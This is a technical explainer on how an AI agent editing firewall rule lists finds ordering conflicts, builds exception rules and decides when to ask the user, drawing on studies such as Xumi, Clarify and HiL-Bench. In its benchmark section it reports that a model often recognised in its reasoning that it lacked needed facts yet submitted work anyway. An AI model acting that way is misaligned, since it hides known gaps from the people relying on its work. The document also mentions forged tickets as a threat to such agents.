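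The agent should keep searching after the first conflict until it has found every overlapping denial. Ding and colleagues warn that fixing conflicts one at a time, without seeing the rest, can create new conflicts and lead to a long or even endless series of repairs.

A language model could also look for conflicts by reading the list. Mondal and colleagues consider whether a model could compare candidate edits itself, and argue that symbolic tools fit better because the inputs have a precise meaning and the goal is exact. The same reasons apply to finding conflicts. The model is still useful for turning the request into a condition and for judging what the conflicts mean to the user.

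### What these tools cannot model

A tool's answer is exact only for the conditions and actions that the tool represents. For example, many firewalls do not recheck the rules for connections that are already open, so an analysis of their rules applies only to new connections.

Tools also have to be able to parse the vendor's configuration language. Batfish could not read all the vendors' configurations in a large cloud network that Mondal and colleagues studied. An agent should therefore check that the tool has read the whole list before relying on a "no conflicts" result.

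Conditions that depend on machine learning pose a more basic difficulty. In *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study routers that send each question to a suitable language model. In their example, a classifier gives a question about quantum tunnelling a score of 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science. Both scores pass the threshold of 0.5, so both rules match. The mathematics rule wins because it has higher priority, although the classifier was much more confident about science.

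Liu and colleagues prove that no program can rule out such collisions in general from the rules alone, because the collisions depend on which questions people ask. A program can calculate whether two rules overlap if their conditions measure how similar a text is to a set of examples. An agent that edits classifier-based rules has to test them on sample inputs, which can reveal a conflict but not prove that there is none.

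These methods can prove that N would override rule 3 for a certain packet, but they can't determine whether the administrator intended that.

### How much the naive check gets wrong

Ding and colleagues measured the harm done by ignoring earlier rules. Their system, Xumi, turns plain-language requests into access list rules, finds conflicts and prompts the network's operators to choose how to resolve them. It removes false alarms, like the apparent conflict with rule 4, by computing effective matches.

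It also removes false alarms about traffic that never passes the place where the conflicting rule applies. A large network has separate lists on many router interfaces, the points where links connect to a router. Suppose a new rule permits all traffic from one data centre, and a list on some interface denies web traffic to a second one. If traffic between the two never crosses that interface, the conflict has no effect. Xumi checks each conflict against the network's routing paths and discards any that lie on none of them.

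The experiment used three synthetic networks. One resembled a university campus network with 41 routers, one was based on Microsoft's global data centre network with 171, and one was an enlarged version of the Microsoft-based one with 1,026. Each list contained 20, 200 or 2,000 randomly generated rules. For each setting, the researchers picked ten new rules at random and averaged the results over five runs.

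They scored a method by the share of existing rules for which it found exactly the right set of conflicting traffic. This measure is strict. In the six-rule example, the naive check of N would score half, because it would be right only about rules 1, 2 and 5. It would be wrong about rule 4, and also about rules 3 and 6, because it would include packets that earlier rules decide.

Averaged over all settings, Xumi was 3.33 times as accurate as the naive method, 2.23 times as accurate as a version that checked only paths, and 1.15 times as accurate as a version that used only effective matches, which take account of earlier rules. Most of the gain therefore came from effective matches. But in the two larger networks, the path check alone did better than effective matches alone when lists had 20 or 200 rules.

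With 2,000 rules per list, Xumi was 16.2 times as accurate as the naive method on the campus network, but only 1.75 times as accurate on the largest network. Ding and colleagues explain that the same number of rules overlaps less in a network with more distinct addresses and flows. The rules were random, so the gain on real lists may be quite different. The experiment is also better evidence of how much accuracy the naive method loses than of how reliable Xumi is, because the standard of correctness depends on the same two corrections that Xumi makes.

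Xumi took 0.003 seconds to check one new rule against one list on the campus network with 20 rules per list. With 2,000 rules per list, it took 17 seconds on the data centre network and a little over five minutes on the largest network. If the new rule's traffic crossed every interface of the largest network, the whole check could take up to two hours on three servers. Xumi is slow at this scale partly because it breaks each rule down into the smallest flows it has on record, which can run to millions.

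An agent should be more careful with the path check than with effective matches. Routes change when links fail, so traffic may start crossing an interface it didn't cross before. Yuan and colleagues therefore assume that packets can take any path the network's layout allows. An agent can list conflicts on unused paths lower in its report, but it should not leave out a conflict if the rule involved protects something important.

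### How often real lists contain conflicts

The best figures on real lists come from Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis*, the published version of their paper on disambiguation. They extended Batfish to count overlaps in the networks of a major cloud provider and a university campus.

| Network | Kind of list | Lists examined | Lists with overlaps or conflicts |
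|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | access lists | 237 | 69 (29%) with overlaps |
| Cloud | route maps | 800 | 140 (17.5%) with overlaps |
| Campus | access lists | 11,088 | 37.7% with conflicts; about 18.6% without simple subset cases |
| Campus | route maps | 169 | 2 (1.2%) with overlaps |

The overlaps were concentrated in a minority of lists. Of the 69 cloud access lists with overlaps, 48 had more than 20 overlapping pairs, and one, which filtered traffic from outside the network, had over 100. On the campus, 27% of the access lists with conflicts had more than 20. Route maps were usually simpler, and only three of those in the cloud had more than 20 overlaps. But the cloud's routers often applied several route maps in sequence, and rules in different maps can overlap too.

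The two campus percentages for access lists differ because one leaves out pairs in which every packet that matches one rule also matches the other, such as a permit for one machine above "deny everything". Leaving these pairs out removes many ordinary exceptions, but the order of the rules in such a pair still matters, since reversing the example would stop the permit from working. The six-rule list would count towards both percentages because of rules 2 and 3.

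These figures count lists, not edits, so they don't measure how often an edit is risky. A narrow new rule may touch none of the conflicts in a crowded list, and a broad one like N can create conflicts in a list that had none. The counts also come from comparing rules in pairs, so they can include false alarms like the one with rule 4. Both networks may be unusual. The cloud figures cover only configurations that Batfish could read, and the campus figures may include many copies of the same list.

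Even so, order affects outcomes in a substantial minority of these access lists, perhaps between a fifth and two fifths on the campus. An agent cannot assume that the list it is editing is one of the simple ones, and checking a single list is quick enough to do before every edit. One university operator told Ding and colleagues that staff there install new rules first and resolve conflicts only when users report them, so the staff would probably not hear about a payroll host that N had left open.

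## Working out which positions for the new rule give different results

The request leaves open whether N should override rule 1, which blocks remote logins from the quarantined subnet, and rule 3, which protects the payroll host. The agent must next find out which positions for N settle these two conflicts differently, and whether any single position can give the user what they want, because sometimes none can.

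### A test for ambiguous priority

Priority is ambiguous when two or more positions fit the request but treat some case differently. Bilal and colleagues turn this idea into a condition that a program can check. Let D be the set of edits that pass all the agent's current checks. The request is ambiguous if D contains two edits, Δ₁ and Δ₂, such that for some source s and some class of traffic c

Path(s, c) after Δ₁ ≠ Path(s, c) after Δ₂.

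A path can end in delivery or in a drop, so the condition covers firewall rules as well as routes. Bilal and colleagues call such a pair an ambiguity witness. They name overlapping rules and priority conflicts as the most common source of ambiguity, because the rules in a configuration must have some order even when the operator doesn't specify one.

For rule N, a login attempt from the quarantined machine 10.1.5.20 to the application server 10.9.1.30 on port 22 is a witness that two positions give different results. The login succeeds if N is above rule 1 and fails if N is directly above rule 6, although both positions give the office new access to the application servers.

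The test can miss an ambiguity if its check is too strict. Suppose the agent turns the request into the check "every office machine can reach every application server on every TCP port". Only the position above rule 1 passes, so the test finds no ambiguity, and the agent opens both the payroll host and the quarantined subnet. A weaker check, that the office gains some access it did not have, also passes at lower positions and so shows the agent that it has a choice. The agent should use the weaker check here, because the user didn't say whether "the office" includes quarantined machines.

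Additional checks can legitimately remove an ambiguity. Bilal and colleagues define several properties that a network may have to keep, such as isolation, which means that a class of traffic from one place cannot reach another. If a written company policy requires the quarantined subnet to stay isolated from the application servers on port 22, placing the new rule above rule 1 fails that check, and only the payroll question remains.

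Read literally, the condition is too broad, because D would include an edit that adds the new rule N and also opens an unrelated server that no check covers. Almost every request would then count as ambiguous, so the agent has to limit the candidates to edits that insert N at one position and change nothing else.

### Seven positions, four behaviours

A list of six rules has seven positions for a new rule, N: above rule 1, between each neighbouring pair, and below rule 6. Moving N from above a rule to below it changes an outcome only if that rule conflicts with N in practice, as rules 1, 3 and 6 do. The seven positions therefore produce four different behaviours.

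The agent can confirm this without comparing all 1.1 trillion combinations that N matches. In *A General Framework for Benchmarking Firewall Optimization Techniques*, Misherghi, Yuan and colleagues (2008) divide packets into blocks so that every packet in a block matches exactly the same rules. They prove that two orders of the same rules are equivalent exactly when, for every block, the first matching rule in each order has the same action. In the worst case the number of blocks doubles with each added rule, but in the real lists they analysed it often grew only in proportion to the number of rules.

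The existing rules divide N's packets into seven blocks. The table takes one TCP packet from each.

| Sample packet | Decided now by | N above rule 1 | N between rules 1 and 3 | N between rules 3 and 6 | N below rule 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1.7.20 to 10.9.1.30, port 8080 | rule 6 | permit | permit | permit | deny |
| 10.1.7.20 to 10.9.1.30, port 443 | rule 2 | permit | permit | permit | permit |
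| 10.1.5.20 to 10.9.1.30, port 22 | rule 1 | permit | deny | deny | deny |
| 10.1.7.20 to 10.9.1.10, port 443 | rule 2 | permit | permit | permit | permit |
| 10.1.7.20 to 10.9.1.10, port 8080 | rule 3 | permit | permit | deny | deny |
| 10.1.7.20 to 10.9.1.10, port 5432 | rule 3 | permit | permit | deny | deny |
| 10.1.5.20 to 10.9.1.10, port 22 | rule 1 | permit | deny | deny | deny |

If N is placed below rule 6, it has no effect and does not fulfil the request. The remaining positions produce three different behaviours, and two cases are enough to tell them apart. The login from 10.1.5.20 to 10.9.1.30 on port 22 succeeds only if N is above rule 1. The packet from 10.1.7.20 to the payroll host on port 8080 gets through only if N is above rule 3.

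To check only whether the priority is ambiguous, an agent can compare the results of placing N at the top of the list and directly above rule 6, the lowest position that still works in this example. If both placements give the same result for every packet, so do all the positions between them, because moving N past any rule in between changes nothing.

Positions that give the same result now may give different results after a later edit. N could currently go directly below rule 3 or directly above rule 6 with the same result. But if someone then deleted rule 3, rule 4 would keep port 8080 on the payroll host closed only if N were below rule 4.

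### What a single position can achieve

Mondal and colleagues built a prototype called Clarify that places new rules in routing policies. Their model describes the user's intention as a function M′, which gives the rule that should decide each input after the edit, just as M gives the rule that decides it now. With N as the new rule, M′ has to meet three conditions for all inputs r and r′:

1. M′(r) = M(r) or M′(r) = N.
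2. If M′(r) = N, then N matches r.
3. If N matches both r and r′, and M′(r) = M(r) while M′(r′) = N, then M(r) comes before M(r′) in the list.

The first two conditions describe what adding a rule does. Either its present rule still decides each input or N does, and N can decide only inputs that it matches. The third ensures that one position can produce the intended result. N must be below the rule that now decides r, so that r stays with that rule, and above the rule that now decides r′, so that N decides r′ instead. Such a position exists only if the rule for r is higher in the list than the rule for r′.

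The paper's formula for the third condition has "≤" where the version above has "comes before". The strict version is correct, and it matches the paper's explanation in words. With "≤", the same rule could decide both inputs. For instance, rule 3 currently decides packets from the office to the payroll host on ports 8080 and 5432. A user might want to open only port 8080, but no position for N does this, because N would decide both packets if placed above rule 3 and neither if placed below it.

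Suppose the user wants quarantined machines to be able to log in to the application servers, perhaps because the quarantine is about to end, but wants access to the payroll host to stay as it is. N should then decide the login that rule 1 currently decides, and leave the payroll packet on port 8080 to rule 3. The third condition requires rule 3 to come before rule 1, but it comes after, so no position for N works.

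The number of such cases grows quickly with the number of conflicts. If a request leaves k conflicts open, the user may want either the old rule or the new one to win each of them, which makes 2ᵏ combinations. A single position can produce only k + 1 of these, because N overrides every conflicting rule below it and is overridden by every one above it. For rules 1 and 3, that is three of the four combinations. With ten conflicts, it is 11 of 1,024. A user may also want to split one rule's packets, as with port 8080 above, which adds more possibilities. Many of the 1,024 combinations would make no sense, so the ratio doesn't measure how often a single position fails in practice, but an agent still should not assume that a suitable position exists.

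Clarify's search assumes that a single position for the new rule gives every result the user wants. It uses each answer to discard part of the list, which keeps the number of questions small. If the user first says that the payroll host should stay closed, the search discards every position above rule 3 and skips the question about the quarantined subnet. A user who wanted to allow those logins would get a list that blocks them.

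Unlike the full method, the prototype considers only the top and bottom of a list. In the paper's example, a routing policy has two terms that reject routes, followed by one that permits some. The new term permits routes to 100.0.0.0/16 that have a certain label, and sets their metric, a number that routers use to compare routes, to 55. It could go in any of four places. Clarify found a route that the policy would permit with the new term at the top and reject with it at the bottom. When the user chose "permit", the tool put the term at the top. Putting it between the two rejecting terms might also have permitted that route, but with a different result for other routes.

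### Rearranging the existing rules

If no position for N works in the current order, reordering the existing rules may create one. Rule 1 can move to just below rule 3 without changing the result for any packet, because no packet matches both rules 1 and 2, and rules 1 and 3 both deny. N can then go between rules 3 and 1. With N there, quarantined machines can log in to the application servers except the payroll host, which keeps its current access on port 443 and stays closed otherwise.

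Misherghi and colleagues study how such rearrangements can make firewalls faster. In their six-rule example, the constraints they derive allow 40 of the 720 possible orders. They also show that forbidding every swap of two conflicting rules is too strict. Suppose three rules match the same packets, and the first and third accept them while the second denies them. Only one of the two accepting rules has to be above the one that denies. If the rules have no other packets in common, four of the six orders are equivalent, but forbidding those swaps would allow only the existing one.

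Rearrangement is not always possible. If rule 1 blocked all TCP traffic from the quarantined subnet instead of just port 22, moving it below rule 2 would open port 443 on the application servers to quarantined machines. Moving rule 3 above rule 1 would also put it above rule 2 and close port 443 on the payroll host to the office. *Detecting and Resolving Packet Filter Conflicts* (2000) reports that ordering conflicting filters by priority does not always work, and proposes resolving the conflicts by adding new rules, called resolve filters. Moving old rules also makes an edit harder to review, as the Cloudflare outage showed.

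### Exception rules

An exception rule is a narrower rule that goes before the new one and keeps the old outcome for part of what the new one matches. Xumi, the system built by Ding and colleagues, creates such rules from "protect" intents, in which the operator describes in plain language which traffic should keep its present treatment. The operator does this after Xumi has listed the conflicts. Xumi then finds the conflicting traffic that fits the description, writes rules for it with the opposite action to the new rule's, and places them above the new rule.

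The operator can protect a broad category of traffic without going through the conflicts one by one. In an example from Ding and colleagues, the conflicts cover all TCP traffic from one data centre to another and all TCP traffic from a third data centre to anywhere. If the operator protects "all HTTP traffic", Xumi writes exceptions for the HTTP traffic in both conflicts and applies the new rule to the rest. Ding and colleagues leave this choice to the operator because no fixed criterion can capture everything it depends on, such as business considerations.

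With exceptions, all 2ᵏ combinations are possible, because the agent can put N at the top and add an exception for each conflict that the old rule should decide. An exception can also cover only some of the packets that a single rule matches, so N could open port 8080 on the payroll host and leave the other ports as they are.

### Why copying the old rule fails

To keep the payroll host protected, an agent might copy rule 3 to the top of the list and put N just below the copy. But the copy denies all traffic to the payroll host, so the office would lose its current web access to that host on port 443, even though the user asked for more access.

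The office's packets on port 443 are not among rule 3's effective matches, and an exception has to preserve what the old rule decides in practice rather than everything its text matches.

However, exceptions that cover only rule 3's effective matches, the packets it currently decides, would leave a gap. A login from the quarantined subnet to the payroll host matches both rule 1 and rule 3, and rule 1 currently decides it. If the agent put N at the top with only those exceptions, N would let quarantined machines log in to the payroll host. If the user had only deleted rule 1, rule 3 would have blocked those logins.

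Xumi's method avoids both errors because the operator names traffic and not a rule. If the operator protects "traffic to the payroll host", the exceptions cover every packet to that host that the firewall denies now and N would permit, whichever rule denies it. They leave out port 443, where N and the present list agree. For the six-rule firewall, the top of the new list would be:

| New rule | Action | From | To | Traffic |
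|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception A | deny | 10.1.0.0/16 | 10.9.1.10 | TCP ports 0 to 442 |
| Exception B | deny | 10.1.0.0/16 | 10.9.1.10 | TCP ports 444 to 65535 |
| N | permit | 10.1.0.0/16 | 10.9.1.0/24 | all TCP |

Rules 1 to 6 follow unchanged. The login from 10.1.5.20 to 10.9.1.30 now succeeds, the same machine still cannot log in to the payroll host, and the office can still reach port 443 on that host. The agent could also have rewritten N to exclude the payroll host, but describing a /24 without one of its addresses takes eight blocks in slash notation.

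### Building exceptions from single packets

An agent may start with only one distinguishing case. *Safely and Automatically Updating In-Network ACL Configurations with Intent Language* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to turn such a case into a rule. The paper's system, Jinjing, updates access lists in Alibaba's global network. Operators can mark traffic to "open", "isolate" or "maintain", the last of which is an earlier counterpart of Xumi's "protect".

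When an update changes the outcome for traffic that should have stayed the same, Jinjing's solver returns one affected packet. Jinjing then widens each field of that packet as far as it can, as long as every packet in the resulting block gets the same treatment as the first one, both before and after the update. It sets that block aside and repeats the search until it finds no more affected packets. Then it adds high-priority rules to correct each block. Without the widening step, the search could take more than 10³¹ rounds in the worst case.

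With N at the top of the six-rule list and the payroll host marked "maintain", the packet from 10.1.7.20 to the payroll host on port 8080 would widen to all office senders and to ports 444 to 65535. The port range could not extend lower because port 443 has the same outcome before and after. A second round would find ports 0 to 442, and the two blocks are exactly exceptions A and B.

### Choosing between equivalent edits

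Several combinations of position and extra rules can have the same effect. Lu and Sahni (2005) proved that, for rules that test two address blocks, it is NP-hard to find the smallest number of resolve filters that make a first-match list carry out a given policy. Probably no fast method, therefore, finds the minimum for every list. But an agent that inserts one rule into a short list can try each position and count the extra rules that position needs.

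The shortest edit may not be the safest. Xumi puts its new rules at the top, so a new rule overrides any conflicting rule that the operator does not protect. If N is there and the operator overlooks a denial, N opens whatever that denial was protecting. The agent could instead put N directly below rule 3 and write the extra access as two narrow rules at the top, first a denial of logins from the quarantined subnet to the payroll host, then a permit for logins from that subnet to the application servers. This also takes two extra rules and gives the same result for every packet. But if the operator has overlooked a denial above N, that denial stays in force except where the narrow permit overrides it, so the likelier error is a blocked connection that somebody will report. This arrangement is usually the better choice for a new permit, but the risks are reversed for a new denial, because an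 older permit above it could leave open what the operator wanted to close.

Exceptions also make later edits harder. If an administrator deletes rule 3 to open the payroll host, exceptions A and B will still block the office from it on every port but 443. Tian and colleagues warn that unreadable generated rules can slow down engineers diagnosing a failure. The agent should therefore comment each exception with the old rule it stands in for and the request that made it necessary.

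## Deciding whether to ask the user or go ahead

Rule N can open both the payroll host and the quarantined logins, only the payroll host, or neither, depending on where the agent inserts it. The agent can work out these outcomes from the list, but it can't tell from the list which one the user wants, so it has to ask or choose on the user's behalf.

### Four policies for an ambiguous request

The simplest policy is to ask whenever the priority is ambiguous. Clarify, the prototype by Mondal and colleagues, asks the user about such cases, and an agent can use the ambiguity witness described above to determine exactly when to ask. The best argument for asking is that only the user knows what they meant. An open payroll host can also do far more harm than the few minutes' delay from a question.

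However, the user may be the wrong person to ask about rule N. If a written company policy keeps the quarantined subnet isolated, asking the user about rule 1 wastes time and invites them to lift a quarantine they have no authority over. Adding a broad rule to a crowded list could also raise dozens of questions.

A house convention settles the position in advance. If new rules always go at the top, as in Xumi, the requested change always takes effect and anyone who knows the convention can predict the result. But for N, the top is the most permissive position. Xumi reduces this risk by letting the operator protect traffic, and Ding and colleagues also have the operator approve or correct the language model's output after every round. An agent that copies only the convention lacks these safeguards. Putting new rules directly above the default would suit N better, but a new denial there would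 not block anything that an older rule permits.

Another policy is to take the more restrictive reading, which means placing N below rule 3. This is a sensible default for permits, because users who get too little access usually complain. It still fails if the office needed the payroll host on port 8080, and the failure is harder to spot if the agent reports that the office can now reach "the application servers". For a new denial, the most restrictive position is the top, where the rule may block services that older permits kept open.

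The agent can also infer the intention from comments, tickets and past edits, which takes none of the user's time. The stated purpose of rule 1 is to stop remote logins from a quarantined subnet, so a general request about the office probably isn't meant to override it. It's less clear whether the request is meant to override rule 3, which protects the payroll host, because rule 2 already lets the office in on port 443 and that exception may be intentional.

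An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from records. If a tool put earlier permits at the top by default, an agent that studies past edits will mistake the tool's default for the company's wishes. Bilal and colleagues list compromised operational evidence among the threats to such agents, so an agent should verify a ticket that happens to authorise exactly the override in question.

### Comparing the cost of a question with the cost of a mistake

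These policies can be combined by comparing costs. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of a question. The agent should ask if

p × L > c.

Suppose a question takes 3 minutes of the user's time and a mistake takes 200 minutes to find and repair. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a wrong guess is above 3/200, or 1.5%, so the agent should guess only if it is more than 98.5% confident. These times are illustrative, but the required confidence stays high as long as mistakes take much longer to find and repair than questions take to answer.

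The time lost to a wrong guess, L, depends on which way the guess is wrong. Suppose asking takes 3 minutes, and a ticket makes the agent 95% sure that the office should reach the payroll host on every port. If the agent opens the host and is wrong, L is 200 minutes, so the expected loss is 10 minutes and the agent should ask. If the agent is instead 95% sure that the host should stay closed, a wrong guess means that somebody complains and the repair takes perhaps 10 minutes. The expected loss is then half a minute, so the agent can leave the host closed and mention this in its report. With a 10-minute repair, guessing loses less time on average than asking when the agent is more than 70% confident.

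The formula assumes that the user's answer is always right. If answers are wrong with probability e, the expected loss from asking is c + eL, and the condition for asking becomes (p − e) × L > c. If e is 1%, the agent in the first example should ask only if p is above 2.5%.

Real answers can be much worse than that. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people worked with agents on planning tasks such as scheduling drivers. After an agent proposed an incorrect plan, people's replies left out the fact needed to correct it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for replies from a language model playing the user. An agent therefore shouldn't treat "here is my plan, tell me if anything is wrong" as a substitute for asking about the payroll host. Tests with simulated users may also make asking look more effective than it is.

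#### Edits that nobody can undo

Moving N below rule 3 closes the payroll host again but does not recover data that someone has already copied. If such a leak is as bad as losing 20,000 minutes, the agent needs more than 99.985% confidence to go ahead, so in practice it should always ask before overriding a security denial. It should also ask before making an edit that might cut off the administrator's own connection, because nobody may then be able to reverse the edit remotely.

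It is hard for an agent to show that its guesses meet the 98.5% accuracy threshold. Even 200 correct guesses in a row would barely be enough evidence, because an agent that was wrong 1.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting them all right.

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that the stated confidence of recent models matches their average accuracy better than before, but finds no consistent improvement in how well they distinguish tasks they will solve from tasks they won't. If an agent reports 95% confidence on each of 100 edits and gets 95 right, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't show which five edits it should have asked the user about.

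#### Repeated interruptions

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) names three costs of asking the user a question: interrupting them, delaying the work, and losing their trust if the agent asks too much. Users who have learned to click "yes" also give worse answers, so asking too many questions raises both c and e.

An agent can save the user time by collecting its questions and asking them together. Suppose the user spends 2 of the 3 minutes per question switching attention and 1 answering. Ten questions then take 30 minutes if asked separately, but 12 if asked together. The agent can also record an answer such as "quarantined machines never count as part of the office" and apply it to later edits. It should store the date and who answered, because the quarantine may end.

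### What people expect to win

An agent would need to ask fewer questions if people agreed on which rule should take precedence. *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) tested how the method of settling conflicts affects people who set file permissions. The 54 participants were students in technical subjects who had never been system administrators. Each did 12 tasks on an imaginary music department's file server, and six involved a conflict between a permission and a denial.

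One group of 18 participants used the standard Windows interface and the Windows method for resolving conflicts between rules. A rule for a file overrides a rule for the folder that contains it, but if two rules for the same file name different people or groups, the one that denies access takes precedence. A second group of 18 used the same method in a grid that displayed who could actually open each file. A third group used the grid with a new method, in which a rule for a person also overrides a rule for a group that includes them, and a denial takes precedence only if neither rule is more specific overall. The experimenter warned participants that rules can combine in unexpected ways but did not explain the methods.

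| Task | Goal | Grid, specific rule first | Grid, Windows method | Windows interface and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | a person's own permission survives a group's denial | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Kent | a group's denial overrides a person's own permission | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Lance | a person's denial for a folder overrides a group's permission for one file in it | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Adria | the reverse of Lance | 61% | 83% | 39% |
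| Jana | a person gets access although one of her groups is denied it | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo | the same as Jana, with other files and people | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The percentages are the shares of participants who completed each task correctly. The largest gap between methods in the same grid was 78 percentage points, in the Jana task. When the specific rule came first, participants only had to give Jana her own permission. Under the Windows method that permission had no effect, yet many users of the Windows interface added it and assumed they had finished. *More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011), the version published two years later, reports significant differences in five of the six tasks and concludes that a better interface cannot correct some of these effects.

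The Jana result suggests that people expect a rule about one person to override a rule about a group. An agent could reasonably apply this to a request that names a single machine. But the Charles and Kent tasks share the same structure but have opposite goals, and neither method did well on both. N is a broad rule added to older, narrower ones, so it resembles these two tasks more than Jana's.

If senders are treated as people and receivers as files, the two methods give different results for N. Rule 3 covers a narrower receiver than N but a wider range of senders, and its denial stands under both methods. Rule 1 covers a narrower range of senders than N but a wider range of receivers. The specific-first method treats that as a tie and denies the login. The Windows method follows N because its receiver is narrower, so the quarantined machines get in.

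The study is indirect evidence about expectations, because the researchers assigned participants goals and measured whether they achieved them. But it does support a warning about restrictive defaults, as Reeder and colleagues point out that people who can't get the policy they want may set a looser one than they need. For example, a user who finds the payroll host blocked might tell the agent to "just open everything".

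In *Escape From the Matrix*, Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2009) studied how people state policies in their own words. They interviewed 12 computer science professors about who should see what in the software their department used for job applications. The professors knew the process well, but the rules they first stated would have produced a dozen incomplete and self-contradictory policies. Some of the problems remained after the interviewers prompted them for more.

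Nine of the 12 professors stated rules by analogy, such as "treat X the same as Y", sometimes with an exception. Such a rule depends on what already applies to Y, so an agent can't place it without reading the existing list. The professors also spoke of an "application" as one thing when its parts needed different rules. Similarly, "the application servers" in the request for N includes a payroll host. Only four professors mentioned that one person can hold two roles or change roles, such as a graduate student who later applies for a job in the department. A quarantined office machine also has two roles, and the user who asks for N may well overlook this.

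When the interviewers raised specific requests or scenarios, even the professors who had started with vague principles could give detailed requirements. So people often have a preference they don't mention at first, and a question can bring it out.

### How well agents judge when to ask

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether agents notice that they lack a fact and ask for it. HiL-Bench, developed at Scale AI, contains 300 tasks. Half are software repairs, and half require the agent to turn a question into an SQL database query. The researchers took tasks that strong models could already solve and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each.

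This produced 1,131 gaps, of which 42% are missing values, 36% are requests with several valid readings, and 22% are contradictions. One contradiction closely resembles ambiguous priority. One line of a specification calls for keeping attribution data in web addresses, another calls for removing it, and no rule establishes which line takes precedence.

The agent can ask a simulated human questions. A language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the missing fact if the question targets one. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The researchers kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model did well when it had all the facts.

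The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines two fractions:

Precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

Recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an agent handling N asks about the rule's name, its logging, its expiry date and the payroll host, but not about the quarantined subnet, one of its four questions is relevant, so its precision is 25%. It has resolved one of two gaps, so its recall is 50% and its Ask-F1 is 33%. An agent that asks about everything also scores low. If it resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

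In the next table, a model "solves" a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
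| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

All four models could do most of the work but failed to get the information they were missing. The two GPT models asked about few of the gaps and worked from wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 found more gaps but did not always act on them. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Software tasks were harder than SQL tasks, probably because models have learned so many common programming patterns that they fill gaps with standard answers.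 Firewall rules also have standard patterns, so models may fill gaps in them the same way.

When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the SQL task descriptions without access to the databases or business rules, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, because both conflicting statements were often in the description. With N, the conflict is between the request and the existing list, so an agent that asks its questions before reading the list will probably miss both the payroll host and the quarantined subnet.

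HiL-Bench tasks are designed so that an agent can neither guess the missing facts nor find them in the files. In rule editing, an agent that guesses will sometimes be right, because N has only three working behaviours, and a test that checks only the final list would count a correct guess as success. HiL-Bench doesn't measure how well agents use comments and tickets that do contain the answer.

In a related approach, Pu and colleagues removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, ran agents on each variant to see whether the loss mattered, and kept 285 variants. On one benchmark, which tests the use of software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original task. With one piece of information missing, it solved 60.5%, and being able to ask the user raised this by 13.2 points. With two pieces missing, it solved 38.7%, and being able to ask raised this by 41.9 points.

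Four of the five models that Pu and colleagues tested scored higher on tasks with two missing pieces than on tasks with one, once the models could ask questions. Larger gaps may be easier to notice. Pu and colleagues also found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase, such as "the file", could make a task harder for agents than deleting the detail, because agents confidently assumed a meaning. "The office" is similarly vague but reads as complete, so the request for N gives an agent little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

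#### Results on newer models

Models have quickly become better at deciding whether to ask. In May 2026, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best agents scored around 30% on HiL-Bench when they had to ask. By early December, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard listed Muse Wonder at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3, Grok 4.7 at 76.0 and GPT 6 Astra at 65.3, with margins of error of four to five points.

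These scores are probably percentages of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, because the two older GPT models have 9.7 and 4.3 on the same list, close to their earlier solution rates and far below their Ask-F1. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3, up from 24% in the original results, so Scale probably changed or repeated some of the tests. The best new models solve about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6 does, even at its higher score.

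However, an agent edits a live firewall only once, so success in one of three attempts overstates its reliability. Zhou found less encouraging results in November 2026, when testing four frontier models on 43 planning tasks in which a simulated operator held facts the agent lacked. Optimisation software determined which of these facts changed the best plan, and the researchers added similarly worded facts that made no difference. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. They asked many questions but were poor at identifying which answers would change the plan.

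Rule editing is easier in this respect, because an agent can compute which questions matter. For N, only the questions about rules 1 and 3 matter. An agent that does this doesn't need the model's judgement to notice the ambiguity, but it still needs judgement to decide whether a comment or a ticket already answers the question.

### When to ask during a task

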